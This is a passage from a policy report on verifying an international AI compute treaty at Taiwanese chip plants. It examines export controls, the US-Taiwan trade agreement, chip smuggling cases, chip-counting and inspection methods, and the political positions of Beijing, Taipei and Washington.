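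The same rule requires licences for all exports of advanced chips to those countries except China, which was already restricted. BIS considers the other countries likely transit points. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre in a third country if the data centre sells cloud services to Chinese companies. DIGITIMES's *美國封鎖中國遠端AI算力 BIS新規將星馬5國列為高轉運風險* (2026) describes this as a move from controlling physical chips to controlling overseas data centres.

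Taipei's reaction shows how little say it has in these rules. The ministry said it would exchange views with the United States, follow the details and help companies comply. It added that Taiwanese chip and server companies mostly work to order, so the American customer that placed the order would apply to BIS for the licence.

### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan regulates what it calls strategic high-tech commodities under Article 13 of its Foreign Trade Act. The trade authority keeps one list of goods and another of foreign organisations. A company needs a permit before it exports listed goods or ships anything to a listed organisation.

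Taiwan's list of controlled goods follows the multilateral export control regimes that Taiwan cannot join. In February 2026 the trade authority added 18 items, including scanning electron microscopes and equipment for testing wafers at very low temperatures, according to 聯合新聞網's *經濟部：先進半導體設備等18項高科技產品納出口管制*. The Ministry of Economic Affairs stressed that listed items can still be exported with a permit, which officials grant if they find no risk that the buyer will use the items for weapons.

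In June 2025, Taiwan added 601 names to its export-control list of organisations, among them Huawei and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. Until then, Taiwanese firms had avoided selling advanced technology to the two companies mainly because of American law. Sellers now also need a permit from Taipei. Taiwan added another 265 names in June 2026 and removed 13, which brought the total above 11,480, as 張 reports in *邊境全面攔查！戰略性高科技貨品名單增列265項 無許可證一律不放行*. Customs officers stop a shipment to a listed organisation if the exporter has no permit.

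Taiwan draws on the sanctions lists of the UN Security Council and friendly governments but does not copy the American list in full. A Taiwanese researcher argued in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) that Taiwan should review American listings from before 2022 to close gaps, but should not adopt each new one automatically.

Taiwan uses a separate list of core technologies to keep manufacturing know-how within its borders. According to the Liberty Times, the list covers processes at 14 nanometres and below and packaging methods such as CoWoS. It does not limit the sale of finished chips.

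The largest gap concerns AI servers. Exporting AI chips to China without authorisation was still not a crime in Taiwan in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China as part of US trade deal* (2026). Officials could warn a seller that it might be breaking American law, but prosecutors had to charge some other offence. Kung Ming-hsin, the economy minister, said that Taiwan would add AI servers and the most advanced chips to its control list, which would make it a crime to send them to China without permission. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* puts the maximum sentence at five years.

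The change has been slow. In June, Kung told legislators that his ministry was already working on amendments but needed to agree on them with the security, science and finance authorities (TechNews, *AI 晶片輸中管制加嚴，經長：已著手修法會盡快處理*, 2026). In October, he would not say when the controls would start. In early November, the ministry was still planning to align its rules with the Foreign Direct Product Rule (Chuang, *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, 2026).

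### The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade

Kung gave Taiwan's commitments under the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade as the reason for the new controls. AIT and TECRO signed it in Washington on 12 February 2026, in the form their earlier agreements had taken. It mainly concerns tariffs and market access, but AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* also contains the most detailed promises on chip exports that Taipei has made to another government. Under Article 5.2, Taiwan must:

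- align its export controls with those of the United States, "particularly with respect to the U.S. Foreign Direct Product Rule" on semiconductors;
- make further rules to stop advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and computing hardware from reaching "covered nations", which under American law are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea;
- set up both administrative and criminal enforcement against smuggling and export violations;
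- change its laws so that it can control unlisted goods for reasons of national security, beyond the existing concern with weapons of mass destruction, and can control technology that has no physical form;
- consult Washington regularly with a view to restricting business with organisations on the Entity List and on US Treasury sanctions lists.

The text does not tie these duties to the American rules of a particular date, so the duty to align appears to follow those rules as they change. That would make the November 2026 rule a standard for Taiwan as well.

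The United States promises much less in return. Under Article 5.4, it will take Taiwan's record into account when considering trade preferences, and may do so when administering its own export controls. This resembles a compliance exemption, except that the United States alone decides whether Taiwan has complied and what benefits Taiwan receives for complying.

The agreement does not give inspectors access to chip plants. It reaffirms an existing right to make "compliance visits" in customs cases, such as investigations of duty evasion. Its inspection rules are stricter for fishing boats, where Taiwan must conduct its own labour inspections without notice.

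Article 5.2(9) could obstruct an AI treaty because it forbids Taiwan to enter into arrangements involving "science and technology cooperation with authorities of countries of concern", especially on AI. China would be a leading member of the coalition in the MIRI draft agreement, so an inspection arrangement with the Coalition Technical Body might fall under this ban. Washington could agree to an amendment, and presumably would if it had helped to write the treaty, but the treaty's drafters would need to request one.

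Enforcement is also simpler than in the nuclear safeguards agreement, which provides for binding arbitration. If AIT or TECRO thinks the other side has broken the trade agreement, it consults "when practicable" and then acts under its own law. Under Article 7.4, the United States can still add tariffs for national security reasons. Either side can end the agreement on six months' notice. Taiwan's promises on chip exports would then lapse, but American export law and Taiwan's own statutes would still apply.

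### Whether the trade agreement is in force

The agreement takes effect the day after both sides have confirmed in writing that they have finished their internal procedures. In Taiwan these include a vote in the legislature, which the opposition controls (Wang 2026, *Opposition parties vow strict review of Taiwan-U.S. trade deal*). Sources quoted in *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12* (Chung and Ho 2026) expected the opposition parties to approve the agreement with non-binding resolutions. Trump had just raised tariffs on South Korean goods from 15 to 25 percent because South Korea's parliament had been slow to ratify a similar deal.

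The US Supreme Court then struck down the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce, ruling that the president had exceeded his powers under the emergency law he used to impose them. On 3 March Premier Cho Jung-tai said Taipei was waiting for Washington to tell it where the agreement stood, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification* (2026).

The legislature had not voted on the agreement by May. A Reuters report of 26 November in The Straits Times, *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* (2026), describes the agreement as signed and does not mention ratification. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulations, lists it as adopted, but its entry, *United States and Chinese Taipei signed Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026), dates the adoption to the day of signature. The agreement is therefore probably not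 in force, and Article 5.2 probably does not yet bind Taipei.

Taipei is preparing to carry out the article anyway, and tariffs help explain why. Since the ruling, Washington has found other legal grounds for tariffs, as with the 10 percent duty on some Taiwanese goods in July 2026 that Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026) describes. In November the Trump administration proposed maximum rates of 20 to 40 percent for 14 trading partners, but said it intended to apply lower caps where it had a trade deal, including deals still under negotiation. Taiwan therefore has good reason to keep its side of the unratified agreement.

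This is useful evidence for an AI treaty, though it comes from an unusually unequal relationship. Taipei can act on promises that do not yet bind it if the other side controls something Taipei wants. A coalition whose members disagreed about what to offer Taiwan would find it harder to get the same behaviour.

### Pax Silica as a declaration of adherence

Taiwan has endorsed the principles of Pax Silica, the US-led declaration on AI and chip supply chains, without signing the declaration itself. It was not among the original signatories in December 2025, but on 27 January 2026 American and Taiwanese representatives signed a joint statement in Washington endorsing the principles. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of the initiative, called this a "major milestone" but gave no date for Taiwan's entry, according to the Taipei Times. The month before, when a Taiwanese reporter asked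 about full participation, he had requested room for "sensitive conversations" to continue bilaterally.

Taiwan was still a non-signatory participant at the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026, although the Stimson Center considers it perhaps the most indispensable US partner in AI and semiconductors. Nine more signatories joined that week, including the European Union and Germany, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026). South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have also signed.

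The January statement would create little or no legal obligation under the International Law Commission's tests. It is public, and Kung, who led Taiwan's delegation, could speak for his government on trade. But it endorses principles, and the declaration that sets them out is itself non-binding, so Taiwan cannot take on a firmer duty by endorsing it than the signatories did by signing it.

The joint statement is still a form worth copying. Unlike a declaration by Taipei alone, it has a counterparty, and Washington would find it awkward to deny later that it had accepted Taiwan's promise. The two governments could issue a similar statement to announce that Taiwan adhered to specific articles of an AI treaty.

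The content of Pax Silica would be of less use, because the initiative exists to make the supply of chips larger and more secure. At the June summit, the participating governments were expected to sign a declaration committing them to pro-growth AI policies. The United States announced $50 million for PaxPass, a platform to verify cargo and speed trusted shipments through customs. A treaty body might be able to use such a platform to follow chips between countries, but not to learn how many chips a plant had made.

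### Smuggling and enforcement

American officials say that Nvidia hardware worth billions of dollars has reached China in the past few years despite the controls. US prosecutors are pursuing people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, over about $2.5 billion of servers. Tom's Hardware also reports a raid in Taipei and nine indictments. The $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 H100 chips at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, but the true number would be lower because servers contain other expensive parts.

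Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated in a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because investigators only learn about the shipments they catch, and have to infer the rest from prices, advertisements and traders' accounts.

Taiwan's first known case of smuggling Nvidia chips to China dates from May 2026. 張 reports in *踩美禁令紅線！3台人涉走私輝達高階AI伺服器赴中 經濟部3點表立場* that prosecutors in the port of Keelung, acting on a tip, detained three people who had allegedly filed false export papers for servers bound for China, Hong Kong and Macau. The Insider, a Russian news site summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says at least one shipment had already gone through Japan and Hong Kong. Officers seized about 50 more servers.

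The trade authority's response shows gaps in Taiwanese law. The authority reminded companies that American controls had applied to non-American firms since October 2022, and warned that false export papers could amount to forgery. The suspects' apparent plan to send restricted computers to China was mainly an offence against American law. According to the Epoch Times, the legislature's legal bureau later called for a system of pre-sale checks to stop shipments through third countries.

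Fifty servers may sound like a small leak. If each held eight chips as fast as an H100, however, the shipment contained 400 chips, or 25 times the number the MIRI draft agreement would allow outside monitored facilities. At half their peak speed, 400 such chips would perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second:

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days

The chips in a single shipment could therefore complete a training run at the draft's upper limit in about a month. Export controls can still work despite leaks of this size, because their purpose is to keep China's total computing power well below America's. The same leaks would defeat a treaty meant to prevent every large training run.

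Smuggling of this kind also happens after the chips have left TSMC. The Super Micro and Keelung cases both involved finished servers, and nobody has suggested that the fab that made their chips broke any rule. Inspectors at TSMC could have counted these chips as they were made but would not have seen where they went.

### Whether these controls could replace a treaty

A government that wants to limit AI chips may not need an agreement with Taiwan, because American law already determines who may buy from TSMC. That law does not depend on recognition of Taiwan, a treaty depositary or China's consent. TSMC stopped supplying one of its largest customers within months of being told to. BIS can change the rules in days, as it did in November 2026, while a treaty amendment could take years. The threat of penalties is credible against TSMC, though it might not be against the whole of Taiwan, because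 BIS can fine the company without cutting off Nvidia's supply.

The same approach works to some extent on producers that could join a treaty but refuse. American export rules also apply to Samsung and SK Hynix, because they use American equipment, and to ASML, because its EUV machines contain a light source built in San Diego.

But these controls carry out American policy, which does not limit AI computing power. They restrict where chips go but not how many are sold, so TSMC's American customers can buy as many as the company can make. If an American developer ordered enough chips to build superintelligence, neither the Foreign Direct Product Rule nor Article 5.2 would block the order.

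Washington can also relax the controls when it chooses. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider such sales case by case. Under BIS's formula, the H200 has the same score as the H100, more than three times the threshold. Other members of a treaty would want assurance that one government could not sell exemptions from it.

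The present system would not assure China that the United States was restraining itself. Foundries report on their customers to BIS, and Taiwan consults Washington, but neither has any duty to tell Beijing or an international body how many chips American companies receive. China is also the target of the controls, so it would be unlikely to accept them as proof of American restraint. It has shown that it can imitate them. In October 2025 it announced licensing for foreign goods made with small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with special scrutiny for advanced chips, and then suspended the plan for a year. If the United States and China both enforced such rules, TSMC could face contradictory orders from two foreign governments.

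A treaty could still use these export controls. The United States, as a party, could promise the other parties to apply the Foreign Direct Product Rule according to the treaty's limits and to adopt matching domestic rules for American buyers. American law would then require TSMC to respect those limits, even though Taiwan had not signed the treaty. The foundry rule already makes chipmakers collect some of the information a treaty body would need, such as who designed a chip and roughly how many transistors it has.

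Nuclear safeguards in Taiwan developed in much the same way, but in that case the United States already had its own right to inspect, which it could transfer to the IAEA. The 2026 trade agreement gives the United States no such right over chip plants, so AIT and TECRO would have to negotiate access from the beginning. TSMC would want to know exactly what inspectors would see.

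## Technical studies: what inspectors could verify at chip plants

Inspectors at TSMC would need to find out how many AI chips a plant made and where they went, but not how TSMC made them. Since 2023, several studies have worked out how inspectors might do this, often by adapting methods from nuclear inspections. These are mostly design studies based on earlier literature, interviews and calculations, so their conclusions are about what should be possible.

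### Following a chip through the plant

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed how inspectors had checked compliance with nuclear treaties and adapted their methods to AI chips. Governments would declare every cutting-edge AI chip and every machine that makes them, and inspectors would check the declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds a chain of custody, in which each company documents what it stores and passes on. For TSMC, these ideas would lead to a series of checks like this:

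| Stage | What the company declares | What inspectors check |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Chipmaking machines and monthly output | Machines on site, against the suppliers' delivery records |
| Wafer starts | Blank wafers entering the line for each product | Meters on machines and purchases of materials |
| Wafer testing | Working and failed dies | Test records and the destruction of failed dies |
| Packaging | Dies and memory received, finished chips, rejects | Counts at the doors and the destruction of rejects |
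| HBM supply | Memory stacks delivered to each packaging plant | The memory makers' shipping records |
| Identity | A serial number for each finished chip | A random sample of chips |
| Transfer | The buyer and the destination data centre | Arrival of the same chips at the destination |

The capacity check sets an upper limit on everything after it. Suppose an EUV machine exposes 150 wafers an hour, runs for 600 hours a month and has to expose each wafer 15 times. It can finish at most 6,000 wafers a month, so a fab that declares 10,000 needs two machines. If ASML's records showed that the fab had five, inspectors would ask what the other three were for. They might have an innocent use, because the same machines also print smartphone processors.

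Baker considers three ways to make chips in secret. A company could run its declared machines and under-report their output. To detect this, inspectors would put instruments on the machines or their power supply, look for undeclared purchases of materials, and monitor the exits permanently. A company could also hide extra machines inside a declared fab, so inspectors would compare the building with its plans and search for unlisted equipment. The third way is to build a secret fab, which governments would look for using satellites, suppliers' sales records and challenge inspections.

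A secret fab is the least likely of the three for now. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that covert fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex, though this could change if dangerous systems needed less computing power. The paper also compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Six would track chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. They estimate that governments could set up inspections and continuous monitoring of fabs in less than a year, and they see no major technical obstacle. But they call their assumptions "very optimistic" because these include political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also have low confidence in most of their estimates.

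Inspectors would also have to distinguish AI chips from other products made on the same line. They could study the design files or take finished chips apart, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests. A complete shutdown would be easier to check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) proposes verifying one with satellite images and electricity monitoring. These methods would not work if TSMC stopped making AI chips but kept making phone processors, because the fab would still use plenty of power.

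### One month's output

A worked example shows how accurate the counts would have to be. The figures are round numbers chosen for illustration:

- A fab starts 10,000 wafers a month for one AI chip.
- Each wafer has room for 60 dies.
- 70 percent of the dies work. This share is the yield.
- Each working die becomes one chip as fast as an Nvidia H100.

The month's output is then:

10,000 × 60 × 0.70 = 420,000 working dies

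If the inspectors' count is wrong by 1 percent, 4,200 dies are unaccounted for. They would be enough for about 262 clusters of 16 chips, the largest size that the MIRI draft agreement leaves unmonitored. If an owner put all 4,200 in one place and ran them at half their peak speed, they would perform about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for training runs, in less than three days. They would also be easy to move, since 4,200 working dies come from 100 wafers, which fit in four standard carriers.

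A modern fab is unlikely to lose track of 100 wafers by accident, because its computers follow each one. The yield is easier to misreport because it varies from week to week and usually rises as engineers improve the process, so outsiders cannot know what it should be. If the true yield were 70.7 percent and the company reported 70 percent, it would have 4,200 unreported working dies.

Inspectors could prevent this by watching the company destroy every die it reported as failed. The dies destroyed and the dies sent to packaging would have to add up to 600,000, so a company that reported good dies as failed would lose them. Dies that really had failed would also need to be destroyed, because some may still be useful. Designers routinely switch off the faulty parts of a die and sell the rest. For example, the H100's die has 144 processing units, but Nvidia sells it with at most 132 of them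 switched on.

### Counting memory and packages

Counting stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) gives inspectors a separate estimate of chip production. At five stacks per chip, as in the 80-gigabyte H100, 420,000 chips need 2.1 million stacks. If inspectors at the memory plants can count deliveries to within 0.1 percent, at most 2,100 stacks could go missing undetected, enough for 420 chips.

But memory can also disappear at the packaging plant. Suppose 1 percent of packages fail there, which is 4,200 in a month. If nobody sees the rejects, the company could report 4,200 good chips as failures and keep them, so the uncertainty would be as large as before. If inspectors confirm the destruction of 99 percent of the rejects, only 42 are in doubt. Finished chips are large and have serial numbers, so inspectors could count them almost exactly as they left. The total uncertainty is then:

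420 + 42 = 462 chips, or about 29 clusters of 16

This limit holds even if the die count is badly wrong, because extra dies are of little use without memory. A company that wanted to hide more chips would have to deceive inspectors at several companies, probably in different countries, unless it used memory stockpiled before the agreement or made a chip that needs no HBM. Groq, an American company, designed its first AI chips to use only memory on the die.

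Errors in the same direction add up faster over a year than random ones. If the 1 percent error in the die count were random, high and low months would partly cancel out, and the typical error after 12 months would be about 14,500 dies (4,200 × √12). If the company under-reported by 1 percent every month, the error would be 50,400 dies. Inspectors should therefore check running totals and be suspicious of small errors that always go the same way.

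Even the tighter count would not be enough for the MIRI limits, because the 462 chips left in doubt could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under a month. Accounting at the plants would make it hard to build up a large secret stock quickly, but the parties would still need other ways to find small stocks.

### Sampling at the data centre

Once the chips reach a declared data centre, inspectors can check a random sample instead of all of them. Baker gives a formula, adapted from work by Yonadav Shavit, for the number they need to examine:

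n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here N is the number of chips that should be there, M is the number missing, and p is the chance of noticing that at least one is gone. If 4,200 of the 420,000 chips were missing, inspectors would have to look for 230 chips to have a 90 percent chance of noticing. If only 16 were missing, they would have to look for about 60,000. Sampling can catch large diversions with little work, but cameras and a count of everything that passes through the doors are better at catching small ones.

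The same point affects Baker's encouraging estimate of costs. He calculates that, as a share of the world economy, inspecting AI chips would cost at most a few times as much as nuclear safeguards, and possibly less. But he assumes that a serious violation would need at least 10,000 chips for a year. Another assumption, which matters a great deal to TSMC, is that inspectors can check a fab's output without interrupting production. He says costs could otherwise be much higher.

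Inspectors who sample a chip also have to confirm its identity. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers would not stop a determined cheat. They prefer an identity built into the chip, such as a secret digital key or a physical feature that nobody can copy, and estimate that this would take one to three years to develop.

The Super Micro smuggling case shows how inspectors might be deceived. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how the three men indicted allegedly set up replica servers that did not work, with copied labels and serial numbers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone they meet, test that the equipment runs and examine the labels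 for tampering. They still rate on-site inspections as highly effective, and document checks as weak because documents are easy to forge.

They also think well of a remote method in which a trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. The method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald expect that it could be in use in about a year, while Scher and Thiergart estimate two to four years for a similar system. The estimates may differ because Avellar and Grunewald mainly want to make smuggling more expensive, whereas Scher and Thiergart assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks.

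### What the chips are used for

A chip's location does not show whether somebody is using it for a prohibited training run. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that governments cannot yet verify compliance with rules on computations in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, for instance that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.

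In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. They expect that a cheat could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, while whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation.

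Their working paper, which had not been formally peer-reviewed, draws on existing literature and 18 expert interviews. It covers the use of thousands of chips over several months, so it does not show that anyone could enforce a limit of 16 chips. Many of the tools do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) also does not include exercises in which experts try to defeat a proposed system, and leaves them for future work.

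Methods for counting new chips therefore seem closer to ready than methods for checking what the chips do. In the meantime, the MIRI draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would apply a crude rule. Whenever the available methods cannot verify how chips are used, it would require the chips to be switched off and inspectors to confirm that they stay off.

Inspections at TSMC would also not cover chips it had already sold. *How to Catch a GPU* cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that there are about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. According to the paper, hidden existing chips are the hardest part of enforcement, and would be the first part to become unmanageable if fewer chips were enough for a violation. However, the problem would shrink as these chips went out of date, provided the parties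 tracked new production.

### Chips compared with nuclear material

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. Each die is a separate object that either works or does not, whereas much of the material at a plant that extracts plutonium is liquid or powder, so operators have to estimate how much plutonium there is. A large plant can separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 percent would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Even an honest operator cannot eliminate that error, but inspectors at a chip plant can reduce counting errors by recounting the dies.

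The concentrated supply chain also helps. Baker points out that advanced chips come from far fewer places than uranium and the equipment to process it do.

Chips are easier to hide once they have left the plant. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. A hidden chip looks much like any other computer part. Cooling equipment and power use can reveal groups of chips, but only above a certain size. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones.

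The amount of plutonium needed for a simple bomb has hardly changed since 1945, but the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model falls as developers find more efficient methods. An accounting system that is accurate enough in its first year might therefore not be accurate enough in its fifth.

A cheat could also use finished chips sooner than unfinished ones. For nuclear material, the IAEA similarly assumes that a government could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days but would need one to three months starting from spent fuel. Packaged chips can begin work once installed in servers with power and a network, and 4,200 of them could finish a prohibited run within three days after that. The earlier stages leave more time, because a wafer spends about three months in an advanced fab and its dies can't be used until they are packaged. Inspectors could therefore check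 wafer records monthly but would want to count finished chips daily.

But chips lose their value faster than plutonium. Plutonium taken in 1980 would still work in a bomb today, while a secret stock of chips would be far behind the newest models in five years. A government that wanted a lasting advantage would have to keep diverting chips, and each diversion would give inspectors another chance to catch it.

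### Protecting TSMC's secrets

TSMC could lose a great deal if inspectors were careless with confidential information. Its competitors would like to know its machine settings, the order of its process steps and the yield of each product. Its customers would want their designs and order sizes kept secret. Yields and order sizes are especially hard to protect because inspectors need them to account for the chips a plant makes.

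Inspectors in other fields have dealt with similar worries through managed access, a set of rules that let them check a fact while shielding unrelated secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government facing a challenge inspection may cover sensitive equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of buildings that they choose. In the early 1980s, the countries with commercial uranium-enrichment technology, including the Netherlands, agreed with the IAEA on short-notice visits to the halls where the machines run. Inspectors follow agreed routes that let them check the pipework for changes without studying the machines.

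Most cameras in a fab could watch the doors and loading docks, not the production line. A 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union provides a precedent. American inspectors stationed outside a missile factory at Votkinsk checked outgoing loads big enough to hold a banned missile, but did not tour the production halls. Wafers are much smaller than missiles, so a fab would need few exits and would have to scan bags and boxes as well as lorries.

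Sealed records could protect the production data:

1. Each day TSMC's computers record every wafer's movements and test results. The record stays at the plant.
2. TSMC gives the inspectors a short code calculated from the record, which works like a fingerprint. The code reveals nothing about the contents, but any change to the record would produce a different code.
3. The inspectors later choose a few wafers at random, and TSMC opens only the entries for those wafers, with the machine settings blanked out.
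4. The inspectors confirm that the entries match the original code and the wafers in front of them.

TSMC could still enter false figures from the start, but it would have to choose them before knowing which wafers the inspectors would pick. The inspecting body could then report only whether the totals matched and keep the yield and order figures confidential.

For design files, Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country, working under strict security, compare a few randomly chosen chips with the approved design. Taking apart a finished chip reveals less, because commercial laboratories already take apart chips they buy on the open market.

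Protecting secrets limits what inspectors can verify. A screen that hides a legitimate machine could also hide an undeclared one, and inspectors who see only totals will find it harder to explain a small discrepancy. An agreement would have to specify in advance what TSMC must show if the numbers do not match. Otherwise each discrepancy could lead to a dispute over access while the missing chips might already be running.

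### Moving the checks abroad

Some of this work could take place outside Taiwan. South Korea could admit inspectors to the plants that make most HBM. The Netherlands could report ASML's deliveries and service visits, and the United States could make Nvidia disclose how many chips it had ordered and received. None of these steps needs Taipei's permission, though inspecting Micron's memory plants in Taiwan would.

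Inspections at data centres abroad require even less from the producer, but they can confirm only that declared chips have arrived. To find out whether others are missing, inspectors need a reliable count of the chips the plants made. Nvidia's records would provide one for its own chips, but would not reveal chips that TSMC had made for somebody else, as in the Sophgo case.

The HBM count would be the most useful substitute. In the example above, inspectors at the memory plants could account for all but 420 chips' worth of memory without entering TSMC. But they would have to rely on TSMC's report of 4,200 failed packages, which would raise the total uncertainty to 4,620 chips, more than under the original die count. TSMC could solve this by sending its rejects abroad, where inspectors would count them, test a sample to confirm they were real, and destroy them.

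The parties could also ask for dies made in Taiwan to be packaged in Arizona or another place under a party's control. Inspectors there would see the dies, the memory and the rejects without needing Taiwan's permission. But TSMC would lose part of its business in Taiwan, and the American packaging lines would first have to expand greatly. A secret packaging line in Taiwan would still be possible, but it would need memory that inspectors were counting elsewhere.

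The least intrusive useful request to Taiwan would therefore be to hand over the rejects and let inspectors count what passes through the doors of its packaging plants. This would cover AI chips that use HBM without requiring inspectors to enter a fab. They would have to enter fabs to look for AI chips without HBM, check a limit on fab capacity, or enforce the MIRI draft agreement's restrictions on research into better chips.

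## Political evidence: what Beijing, Taipei and Washington would accept

Counting packages at the doors of a TSMC plant would be fairly simple, but three governments would have to allow it. Taipei controls the site. China and the United States would probably lead any agreement limiting AI computing power, so either could refuse the arrangement. None of the three appears to have said publicly whether it would accept treaty inspectors in Taiwan's chip plants, so outsiders can only infer their positions from what they say about Taiwan, chips and AI, and from how they have behaved in similar cases.

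### What Beijing says the United Nations decided

Japan took Taiwan from China in 1895, and the wartime Allies declared at Cairo in 1943 that it should be returned. Beijing holds that it was returned in 1945, and that the People's Republic then succeeded the Republic of China as the government of the whole country. In a 2022 white paper, the Chinese government argues that Resolution 2758 settled the matter at the UN in 1971 and left no room for two Chinas, or for one China and one Taiwan.

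Some facts support this reading. In 1971 the United States proposed that Beijing and Taipei both have seats, but the General Assembly passed Resolution 2758 first and then never voted on the proposal. The UN Secretariat also calls the island "Taiwan, Province of China".

Taipei and Washington reply that the resolution decided only who holds China's seat. It does not address sovereignty over Taiwan or whether Taiwan may take part in other organisations. In 2007 Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, cited the resolution in stating that the UN considered Taiwan part of China "for all purposes". The United States protested, and UN officials reportedly agreed to stop using the phrase. The lower house of the Dutch parliament backed the narrower reading in a 2024 motion. That could matter for chips, because the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports.

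The narrower reading fits the text better, but Beijing's reading has shaped how UN bodies behave. An AI agreement would run into this problem if its inspectors worked for the UN, because a UN agency would probably have to treat TSMC's plants as Chinese sites. China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, a position Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports its foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun repeating. An organisation outside the UN could choose its own wording, as the Pacific tuna commission did.

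### What Beijing tolerates

Beijing objects to other governments signing agreements with Taipei that have "sovereign implications" or an official character. It argues that countries with embassies in Beijing have accepted that there is one China, and that each official agreement with Taipei makes separation look more normal. Because Beijing considers Taiwan a Chinese province, it would compare the United States letting Taipei negotiate its own arms control terms to China doing the same with Texas.

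Beijing's conduct has been more flexible than this suggests, depending on who governs Taiwan. Ma Ying-jeou of the Kuomintang (KMT), president from 2008 to 2016, accepted the "1992 consensus", an understanding that both sides belong to one China. Taiwan observed the World Health Assembly every year from 2009 to 2016 and signed trade agreements with New Zealand and Singapore in 2013. In 2011 two nominally private bodies signed an agreement on nuclear power safety for Taipei and Beijing. After Tsai Ing-wen of the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) took office in 2016 without endorsing the consensus, the invitations to the assembly stopped.

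Beijing therefore seems to treat Taiwan's participation as a favour it can withdraw. It has never stopped tolerating the IAEA's inspections in Taiwan, perhaps because it benefits from them. A chip inspection arrangement would be safer if it also served China's interests whichever party was in power in Taipei.

China might well accept inspections in Taiwan, because it has no reliable way to learn how many of TSMC's chips American developers receive. If the United States promised to limit its computing power, TSMC's packaging plants would be among the best places to check. China would also lose little, since the inspections would mostly restrict American buyers. Alibaba is training the next version of its main model on its own chips, according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

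Beijing would want a guarantee that the inspectors were not helping to enforce American export controls. Guo attacked those controls again on 4 December 2026, in remarks that Gulf News headlined as a warning of a "technological iron curtain". China would also have to admit inspectors to its own chip plants, since the United States would be unlikely to accept limits that applied only to TSMC's customers.

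### Covering Taiwan through China's accession

Beijing's simpler solution is that its own signature covers Taiwan. China would then have to declare TSMC's plants and admit inspectors to them, and the agreement would not need a clause for non-parties.

The Coalition Technical Body would ask Beijing to let inspectors into a plant in Hsinchu, and Beijing would have to ask Taipei. If Taipei admitted the inspectors at Beijing's request, it would appear to accept Beijing's authority. If Taipei refused, China would be in breach of the agreement because of a factory it does not control.

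Taipei rejects the idea that Beijing could accept treaty obligations on Taiwan's behalf, because the People's Republic has never governed Taiwan and Taiwan's voters did not elect its leaders. Taipei also fears that if Beijing had a treaty duty to control chips leaving Taiwan, it could claim a right to enforce that duty, for example by having its coastguard stop cargo ships outside Kaohsiung. Taiwan would regard such stops as the start of a blockade, though China might call them treaty enforcement.

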